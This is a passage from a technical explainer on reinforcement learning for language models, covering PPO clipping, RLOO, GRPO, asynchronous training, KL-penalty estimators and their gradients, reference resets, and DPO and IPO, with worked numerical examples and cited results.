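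*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The negative average was due to one task on which the unclipped version failed badly.

### The clip and the KL penalty

The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but relative to different policies. The clip compares the policy with π_old, which the system replaces at every batch. A token whose probability grows by 20% per batch stays within the clip at ε = 0.2, yet 50 batches can raise its probability from 0.0001 to about 0.9. The KL penalty compares the policy with the frozen reference, so with β = 0.1 it would by then reduce the reward by about 0.9 each time the policy used that token. However,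 the penalty does not stop a single oversized step from damaging the policy before the damage shows up in the next batch.

Even within one batch, the clip is not a strict limit. It removes the gradient from a sampled token whose probability has moved too far, but all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can push the clipped one further. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also points out that the clip doesn't account for tokens the policy didn't sample.

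Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. It is mainly an alternative to the clip and measures divergence from π_old, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures divergence from π_ref. RLHF with PPO normally uses both the clip and the π_ref penalty, while RLVR often keeps only the clip. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that RLVR can drop the penalty because a program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy drifts, whereas a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on.

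### What RLOO leaves out

PPO was designed to train policies from random weights, where noisy gradients and large updates can ruin training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF has neither problem, because the policy is already a competent language model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their runs, PPO's clip affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it did no harm. Reward also fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1, which suggests that the value model's bias hurt more than its lower variance helped.

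They therefore dropped the value model, the clip and the token-level advantages, and treated the whole response as one action. With k responses per prompt, the RLOO gradient is

(1/k) Σ_i [ R_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j ] · ∇log π(y_i|x)

Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. Including it would multiply every advantage by (k−1)/k, so 0.6 would become 0.45 in the four-response example. A higher learning rate could offset this reduction.

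With GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 68% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset with Llama-7B, the figures were 64% and 32%. The second gap probably exaggerates the difference between the algorithms, because the PPO run may have gone wrong: its responses averaged under 17 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model but keeps the clip. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics, and DeepSeek later used it to train a general model on human preferences, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. For a group of G responses, the advantage of response i is

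A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and the objective is

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} · A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL_{i,t} ]

where |y_i| is the response's length in tokens and KL_{i,t} is an estimate of the KL divergence at one token. The penalty is now a separate term in the objective, so the advantage uses the plain reward. (The next section covers the estimate and the effect of moving the penalty.)

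In the four-response example, the plain rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the GRPO advantages are 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and took one gradient step per batch, so ρ was 1 and the clip had no effect. GRPO in that run was therefore close to plain REINFORCE with a group baseline.

| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
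| **Baseline** | Value model's prediction | Mean of the other responses | Mean of the whole group |
| **Advantage** | Differs between tokens | Same for every token | Same for every token, divided by the standard deviation |
| **Clipped ratio** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **KL penalty** | In each token's reward | In the response's reward | Separate term in the objective |
| **Models called besides the policy** | Reference, reward, value | Reference, reward | Reference, reward |

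Both of GRPO's divisions introduce biases, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens, so each token loses less probability, and wrong answers tend to grow longer. All five open-source PPO implementations examined in the paper also divided by length, although PPO's formula does not.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.6 with the division and 0.88 without it. If four are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, for large groups and pass-or-fail rewards, this is equivalent to RLOO with the policy maximising 2 · arcsin(√p) instead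 of the success rate p. A small gain in p therefore counts five times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. The division also changes the trade-off with the KL penalty. In the four-response example, dividing the rewards by 0.45 has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.45 for that prompt.

The Dr. GRPO variant removes both divisions, which made incorrect answers much shorter in tests. Its advantage estimates equal RLOO's multiplied by (G−1)/G. Lambert sees a drawback in removing the division by the standard deviation, because the policy may learn most from a hard question with a single correct answer.

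If every response in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and some systems discard the group. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that discarding these groups biases the advantages in the rest. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time. Any group of eight that is kept has at least one correct answer, so its success rate is at least 12.5%, and the correct answer's advantage is smaller than it should be.

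### Asynchronous training

In a synchronous system, the update waits until every response in the batch is finished. Reasoning models can write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, so much of the hardware sits idle while the longest responses finish. This idle time wastes more computing now that reinforcement learning is used at a larger scale. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates that post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

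In asynchronous systems, some processors generate responses while others train the policy. The policy has usually changed by the time a response reaches the trainer, so the data is slightly off-policy. Most systems limit this staleness. *DORA* (2026) defines the limit as a maximum number K of policy versions between the one that generated a response and the one being trained on it.

AReaL, a 2025 system, also interrupts responses in progress when new weights arrive and continues them with the updated policy, so a single response can come from several versions of the policy. *Relax* (2026) cites a speedup of up to 2.77 times for AReaL. In the design described in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each generator finishes its current small batch before loading new weights, so every response comes from one version.

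Training can be off-policy even without delays. Systems usually generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Rounding is one cause, because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, in a 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

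### Importance weights

Let q be the policy that generated the responses and p the policy being trained. REINFORCE uses an average over p's responses. Importance sampling estimates that average from q's responses by weighting each one by p/q, the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. If p is 1.5 times as likely as q to produce a response, that response gets a weight of 1.5.

Importance weighting is exact on average but impractical for long responses, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1% more likely under p, the weight is about 21,000, and that one response dominates the batch. Practical methods reduce the weights but introduce some bias. Truncated importance sampling weights each token separately and caps the weight, often at 2. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) gives each response a single weight, the geometric mean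 of its token ratios, which does not grow with the response's length. Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO) limits the weights but keeps a gradient for every token, whereas PPO's clip can remove the gradient from rare but important tokens, such as those in a key step of an argument.

Stale data also creates a problem inside PPO, because π_old has two jobs. It is the policy that generated the data, which the importance weight needs, and the starting point from which the clip limits movement. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) separates them:

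( π_prox / π_behav ) · min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), where ρ = π / π_prox

Here π_behav is the policy that generated the data, and π_prox is a recent version of the policy being trained. In tests on 16 video games, even slightly stale data hurt ordinary PPO, while the version that separates these two policies lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old. AReaL uses the separated version.

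Advantages can also go stale. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the advantages and the weights. It reports gains that persist when the data is 64 steps old, and training that is 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

### Drift and score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026) explain in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that small mismatches between the trained policy p and the sampling policy q can also build up over training. The identity behind baselines, E[∇log p] = 0, holds only if the responses are sampled from p. If they are sampled from q, the average of ∇log p is not zero, and following it pushes p towards q. This would happen even if every response earned the same positive reward and there was nothing to learn.

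Imitating q is harmful, unlike imitating a fixed model, because q is a stale or less precise copy of p that the system keeps refreshing from p. Each round adds q's errors to p and copies them back into q. Marek and Ryabinin call this pull drift. A group baseline reduces it but does not remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake.

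Their correction, score centering, subtracts the unwanted average from each token's gradient:

∇log p(y_t) − Σ_v q(v) · ∇log p(v)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v. Storing q's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens worked as well as using the whole vocabulary and added less than 1% to training time.

They tested it by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics while generating responses at reduced precision. With mild rounding, even uncorrected training was stable. With the most severe rounding, score centering reached 30% accuracy, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%. In a separate test, they used a smaller model and refreshed q only every 64 steps. Combining score centering with importance weights worked best in that test. PPO's clip worked despite the staleness but failed under rounding errors. They made these mismatches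 extreme so that failures would appear in short runs. Marek and Ryabinin expect milder mismatches to cause the same problem more slowly. Their experiments support this but do not establish it for full-scale training.

A follow-up, *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), adds a reverse KL penalty that keeps the policy p close to q, the version that generated the data. Like PPO's clip, this does not replace the penalty against the frozen reference.

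## Estimating the KL penalty and choosing where to apply it

The KL divergence from the frozen reference is a sum over every response the policy could give, so for a language model, like Z(x), it can't be computed exactly. Training systems instead estimate it from the responses they have already sampled. They differ in which formula they use and in whether they subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. Some of these combinations barely restrain the policy.

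The sum does break into smaller pieces, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

KL(π || π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_{<t}) || π_ref(·|x, y_{<t}) ) ]

Each term compares the two models' distributions over the next token, and summing over the vocabulary gives its exact value. Averaging over all possible openings y_{<t} still requires sampling. Computing the exact terms also takes a lot of memory. For a 1,000-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, it requires 50 million log-probabilities from each model, while an estimate from the sampled tokens alone requires 1,000. Most systems therefore use only the sampled tokens.

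### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared three formulas that need only the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. Let u = π_ref/π, the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log-ratio from the penalised reward. Its average is the KL divergence by definition, but it is negative whenever the policy samples a token that the reference finds more likely. k2 is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 fixes both problems by adding u − 1 to k1. Over the policy's samples, u averages Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the extra term averages zero and leaves the mean alone. And since log u is never greater than u − 1, k3 is never negative.

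Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B:

| | A | B | Average under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| **π** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| **π_ref** | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| **k1** | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| **k2** | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| **k3** | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The exact divergence is 0.144 nats. A single k1 sample misses it by 0.55 nats, and a single k3 sample by 0.05. Schulman found a similar gap with two normal distributions whose divergence was 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, and that of k3 was 1.4 times. When he increased the divergence to 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value, and the bias of k2 grew from 0.2% to 25%.

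k3 is not always less noisy, however. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees it a lower variance than k1. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5. On the rare occasions when the policy samples A, u is 500 and k3 is 493, while k1 is −6.2. The standard deviation of k3 is then about 70 times that of k1. The paper proposes a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a sampled value with its exact average wherever that average is computable. Here that means using the whole next-token distribution, so in the table's example it would return 0.144 every time.

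### In the reward or in the loss

An unbiased estimate of the KL can still give a biased gradient. The average of an estimator k depends on the policy's weights in two ways, because they affect both the value of k for a given response and how often the policy gives that response. By the product rule,

∇E_{y∼π}[ k(y) ] = E_{y∼π}[ ∇k(y) ] + E_{y∼π}[ k(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

When a system subtracts k from the reward, REINFORCE treats k as a fixed number, so the gradient includes only the second term. Adding k to the loss instead gives only the first term, because the software differentiates k but takes the sampled tokens as given. Tang and Munos (2025) warned in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that several open-source projects make this mistake. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived what happens with k1 and k3 in each position in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

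Putting k1 in the reward leaves E[∇k1] out of the gradient without changing the result. Since π_ref is fixed, ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero under π by the same identity that permits baselines. The remaining term, E[k1 · ∇log π], is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL.

Moving k1 to the loss leaves only the gradient term that averages to zero. The penalty then has no effect on average, whatever the value of β, but it adds noise to each update, and a larger β adds more noise.

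k3 in the loss is the form that GRPO uses. Differentiating it gives ∇k3 = (1 − u) · ∇log π. The 1 averages out, which leaves

−E_{y∼π}[ u · ∇log π(y) ] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref || π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL, so the policy moves toward the optimum of the forward penalty, β · π_ref / (Λ − r), instead of π*. (Tang and Munos call this KL the reverse KL, because its arguments are in the opposite order from the KL they started with.) They regard this as a bug, since all of the restraint on the policy comes from the optional term u − 1. Doubling that term would double the strength of the penalty, even though k3 would still be an unbiased estimate of the KL.

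The last case, k3 in the reward, gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. When the policy is close to the reference, the two gradients are nearly equal, so they almost cancel.

Suppose the policy in the two-token example has a single weight w and outputs A with probability σ(w). At w = 0, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| | Gradient if A | Gradient if B | Average | What the average equals |
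|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k1 in the reward** | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 | Reverse KL gradient |
| **k1 in the loss** | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | Nothing |
| **k3 in the reward** | 0.097 | −0.047 | 0.025 | Reverse minus forward |
| **k3 in the loss** | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | Forward KL gradient |

When the gradient is positive, training lowers w, which moves A's probability from 0.5 towards the reference's 0.25. With k3 in the reward, this pull is less than a tenth as strong as intended.

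The gradient from putting k3 in the reward can also point the wrong way. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.1, the correct gradient is −0.099, which raises A's probability towards 0.25. k3 in the reward gives +0.051 and lowers it further, because k3 is positive for every token whose probability has changed. When the policy samples a token that has become too rare, subtracting k3 lowers the reward and makes the token rarer still. k1 is negative for that token, so subtracting it raises the reward.

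Two other methods also give the right gradient. One is to put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. In the table, the two k3 rows add up to 0.275. The other is to put k2 in the loss. Although k2 is the only estimator whose value is biased, its gradient is unbiased because it equals log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, the same as for k1 in the reward.

### Later tokens and older samples

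The analysis so far treats a response as a single choice, but in a real response an early token also affects how far the policy and the reference diverge on later tokens. Suppose both are equally likely to open with a certain word but continue very differently. The true gradient of the KL penalty discourages that opening. RLOO with k1 in the reward captures this effect because the log-ratio of the whole response multiplies the gradient of every token. A penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately and misses this effect, so k2 in the loss gives only part of the true gradient. With k3 in the loss, the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses, because the openings are sampled from the policy and a forward KL would need them sampled from the reference.

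Tang and Munos tested how much these errors matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and plotted reward against KL. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss did about as well as the correct gradient, probably because the forward and reverse KL are almost equal when the policy has barely moved from the reference model. They then trained the same small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, whose distribution was far from its own at the start. k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, and gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced it fastest. Tang and Munos suspect the choice of gradient could also matter in long reinforcement learning runs, but did not test this.

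Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found another error in GRPO's penalty. GRPO weights its reward term by the ratio π/π_old to correct for stale responses, but leaves the ratio out of the KL term. They replace k3 with (π/π_old) · k3.

The ratio matters even when the data is fresh and the ratio equals 1, because its gradient is ∇log π. Differentiating its product with k3 therefore gives both terms of the full gradient, ∇k3 + k3 · ∇log π.

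On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, their method's best score was 52%, compared with 41% for GRPO and 47% for the recipe from *DAPO* (2025), which has no KL penalty. These gains can't be attributed to the corrected penalty alone, because the method also clips differently and regularly replaces its reference policy.

### The four settings in training

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using RLOO with five responses per problem and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A program set the reward by checking the final answer, so the experiments show how each setting affects optimisation, but not how well it prevents the policy from exploiting a reward model trained on human judgements.

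With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely, for both models and at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and at β = 0.05 it performed about the same as with no penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient is zero.

k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were both stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models. The table shows its average relative improvement over k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. The familiar tasks were two mathematics tests, and the unfamiliar ones were college physics, chemistry and biology.

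| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The advantage is consistent, but the two models improved on different tasks, so the results give little support to a general rule that the correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks. The cause is also unclear, because the same β does not make two penalties equally strict. Both settings scored higher when β was lower, so part of the gain could come from k1 in the reward restraining the policy less. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy of both sets of models and concluded that neither explained the difference. A shorter test at β = 0.1 does favour the correct gradient, since all three settings with an unbiased gradient, including k3 in both the reward and the loss, beat k3 in the loss alone.

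In a separate on-policy test, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 predicted the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty worked best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training. The researchers trained the same model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old and β = 0.005. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a limit of 10 updates. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward again scored higher. None of the four settings has an unbiased gradient on stale data, so the evidence for this result comes from the experiments, not the derivation.

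### Setting β

The simplest choice is to keep β fixed for the whole run. This sets the price of drift but not the amount. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target KL instead and adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

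β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

One of their tests had a target of 8 nats. If the KL divergence is 10 nats, the relative error is 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Doubling β would take about 35 such updates. When the divergence is below the target, β falls in the same way.

With an adaptive β, the scale of the reward doesn't matter, because doubling every reward makes the controller settle at twice the β. The drawback is that the controller keeps lowering β until the policy reaches the target KL, even when further drift brings almost no extra reward.

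### Resetting the reference policy

In a long run, the policy can move so far from its starting point that the penalty dominates the loss and progress slows. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) addresses this by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy from time to time and restarting the optimiser. The penalty drops to zero at each reset and then grows again. Zhang and colleagues reset either after a set number of steps or when the average KL per token passes a threshold.

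Resets weaken the tie to the original model. If training reaches π* exactly and π* becomes the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to π* · exp(r/β), and therefore to π_ref · exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for half the original β. After n rounds, the effective β is β/n. In the earlier example with three responses, one reset at β = 1 raises the optimal policy's probability of the best response from 53% to 80%.

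In this idealised case, a smaller β would achieve everything that resetting does. But real runs stop well short of π* between resets, and the path they take affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets worked better than a smaller β or a β that shrinks during training.

### Training without the penalty

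Some recipes for training reasoning models set β to zero. DAPO's objective, for example, is close to GRPO's without the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in omitting the KL term. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recent models trained without the penalty.

Learning to reason step by step takes a model far from its starting point, so a KL penalty opposes a change that the developers want. Shah and colleagues add that DAPO's developers wanted more exploration and wanted to save the memory used by the penalty's reference model. These recipes also have no reward model that could become unreliable as the policy drifts.

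*Scaling Up RL* found that a KL penalty helps even for reasoning. The penalty kept entropy up better than DAPO's own techniques or a change in sampling temperature, and it made training more stable. Dymetman notes that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the starting model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from losing abilities that the reward does not measure. For RLHF proper, according to Lambert, most implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty against a reference policy.

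### Proposals from 2026

Several 2026 papers keep a penalty but change the reference it measures distance from. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the usual penalty and PPO's clip increasingly conflict, because the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point while the clip keeps it near its latest version, which moves away from that starting point. They use two KL penalties, one measured from the initial model π_0 with weight α and one from the current policy π_t with weight 1−α. Together these are equivalent to one penalty whose reference is proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α) and moves as the policy does.

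They tested the idea on a helpfulness task based on human preferences, with another language model as the judge. Responses from ordinary PPO beat the initial model's 81% of the time. PPO with two penalties did so 88% of the time, and 90% when it also kept the clip. In direct comparisons, these two versions beat ordinary PPO 59% and 60% of the time.

In theory, the moving reference leads to a final policy that a fixed reference could also reach. Once the policy stops changing, π_t is the policy itself, and solving for it gives π_0 · exp(r/(αβ)) up to a constant, which is the ordinary optimum with a KL weight of αβ. A lower effective weight could therefore explain some of the higher win rates. But He and colleagues also compared the methods across a range of KL divergences, and theirs earned more reward at the same divergence, so the path the policy takes during training seems to matter too.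 They then replaced PPO with weighted supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy imitates its own responses, each weighted by (π_0/π_t)^α · exp(A/β).

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a moving reference, an exponential moving average of the policy, which in effect resets the reference slightly at every step. The method also replaces the single-token KL estimate with one computed over the k most likely tokens. This reduces sampling noise and takes a fraction of the computation needed for the full vocabulary.

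Other proposals limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the data, so they are alternatives to PPO's clip more than to the penalty against a frozen reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains the policy to match an explicit target distribution, which limits this drift without a separate penalty. In its experiments with models trained from scratch, GRPO needed a KL penalty against the data-generating policy. Without one, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end. The paper still added a small KL penalty to both its own method and GRPO when it fine-tuned a language model on school mathematics problems.

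Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, object to measuring drift by probability ratios. A token that goes from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, although its probability has risen by less than 0.001. One that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has lost 19 percentage points, but its ratio is 0.81, which PPO's clip allows at ε = 0.2. Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), penalises the change in probability itself. As a token moves away from its original probability, its gradient shrinks smoothly, reaches zero at a chosen limit and reverses beyond it, whereas PPO's clip never reverses the gradient. In their tests, ordinary KL penalties could do worse than DRPO, and they attribute this to the ratios that reappear in the KL's gradient.

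*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, both in RLHF and in training with verifiable rewards. The gradient penalty favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the reward.

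## How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the sampling, scoring and KL estimation described so far by rearranging the formula for π*. The formula gives the optimal policy for any reward. Solving it for the reward shows which reward a given policy is optimal for. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this to fit the policy directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

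### Solving for the reward

The optimal policy is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

This still contains Z(x), the sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. If both responses answer the same prompt, β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

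P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

Everything on the right is easy to compute, since it takes only the probabilities that two models give to two known responses.

The earlier example had three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, their log-ratios under the optimal policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The third log-ratio minus the first is log(0.529/0.2) − log(0.179/0.5) = 2, which is the true difference in reward. Each log-ratio is 1.03 below its response's reward because log Z is 1.03.

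The cancellation fails for responses to different prompts. Suppose every response to a second prompt has a reward of 0. The optimal policy for that prompt is then the reference policy, so all its log-ratios are 0. The best response to the first prompt has a reward 2 higher than any of these, but its log-ratio is only 0.97 higher. DPO therefore needs pairs of responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and his co-authors also derive a version for rankings of three or more responses.

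### The implicit reward

DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality, even though a policy's probabilities have to sum to 1, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. Subtracting β · log Z(x) from any reward turns it into an implicit reward. Because this term is constant for each prompt, subtracting it doesn't change the predicted choices or the optimal policy.

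The policy is therefore always optimal for its own implicit reward, even halfway through training. DPO adjusts that reward until it predicts the preference labels, and does not require a second stage of optimisation.

A higher implicit reward means that the policy favours a response more than the reference did, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The response may still be less probable than the other one in the pair. Suppose the reference gave the rejected response ten times as often as the preferred one, and the policy gives it five times as often. The implicit reward then ranks the pair correctly, although the policy still favours the rejected response. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured this difference on held-out pairs with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference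 Optimization*. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of the pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities ranked 50% correctly, up from 44% before training.

DPO also inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption that responses can be scored on a single scale. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences can deviate from this formula even when everyone agrees on the order, and Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error.

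### The loss and its gradient

Write y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one, and Δ for the margin between their log-ratios:

Δ = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ). This is the loss that trains a reward model, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. Its gradient is

−β · σ(−βΔ) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

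Training moves against the gradient, and each factor has its own effect:

- The bracket pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one.
- σ(−βΔ) is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference. It rises to 0.88 if the implicit reward favours the rejected response by 2, and falls to 0.12 if it favours the preferred one by 2. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence.
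- β scales the whole update.

Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without the σ(−βΔ) weighting.

The loss depends only on the margin, so different changes to the policy can reduce it equally. Log-ratios of 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one give the same margin as −1 and −3. In the first case, the preferred response has become 2.7 times as likely as under the reference. In the second, it has become 2.7 times less likely, but the loss is just as low because the rejected response's probability has fallen further. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes this fall in both probabilities as a core issue with DPO.

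### One DPO update and one policy-gradient update

| | DPO | RLHF with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of responses** | A fixed dataset | The current policy |
| **Signal** | One label per pair, which gives the two responses equal and opposite weights | A separate penalised reward for each response, minus a baseline |
| **Models needed** | Policy, reference | Policy, reference, reward model |
| **Text generation** | None during training | At every step |
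| **KL divergence** | Not measured | Estimated from each batch |

DPO can run with less than the table lists. The responses it trains on never change, so an implementation can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them, which halves peak memory use, according to Lambert.

Ideally, the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, but developers often use public datasets generated by other models. If the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and then use it as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

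The two updates have more in common than the table suggests. Let g be the difference in implicit reward between two responses, and let p be the share of labellers who prefer the first. With two responses per prompt, RLOO gives the first response an advantage of

(r₁ − r₂) − g

Averaged over the labellers, DPO gives it a weight of

β · ( p − σ(g) )

If p follows the Bradley-Terry formula, both are zero when g equals r₁ − r₂, as it does under π*. In the earlier example with four responses, the first and fourth differ by 1.2 in reward and, at β = 0.1, by 0.3 in implicit reward. RLOO would give the first an advantage of 0.9. In DPO, the implicit reward predicts that 57% of labellers will choose the first response, while the true rewards imply 77%, so training widens the gap until the two match. But DPO makes this correction only for pairs in its dataset, whereas RLOO makes it for whatever the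 policy currently writes. (The next section covers when this leads to different policies.)

### When the labels always agree

DPO's update reaches zero only if some labellers disagree. If they all agree, p is 1 and σ(g) would have to be 1, which no finite gap g can achieve, so training keeps widening the gap without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the rejected response then ends up with zero probability, however large β is.

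Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people would prefer one response to another, three labellers will all choose the preferred one 51% of the time. With one label per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous.

In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because only an infinite difference in reward can explain a preference that never varies. In practice, reward models underfit such data and give finite scores, so the KL penalty still restrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to protect it in this way. Stopping training early helps. Similar pairs with opposite labels may also help, because the model uses the same weights for all pairs.

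Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the data. This probability cannot exceed 1, so it cannot overwhelm the KL penalty, whose weight they call τ. Suppose the data contains two responses equally often and labellers always prefer the first. Against a random draw, the first wins 75% of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and the second wins 25% of the time. The difference is ½, so the optimal margin is ½ divided by τ. The IPO loss pulls every pair towards that margin:

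( Δ − 1/(2τ) )²

At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. The update widens the margin when it is below the target and narrows it when it is above. If the reference gives both responses a probability of 50%, IPO gives the better one 99% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. DPO approaches 100% in all three cases.

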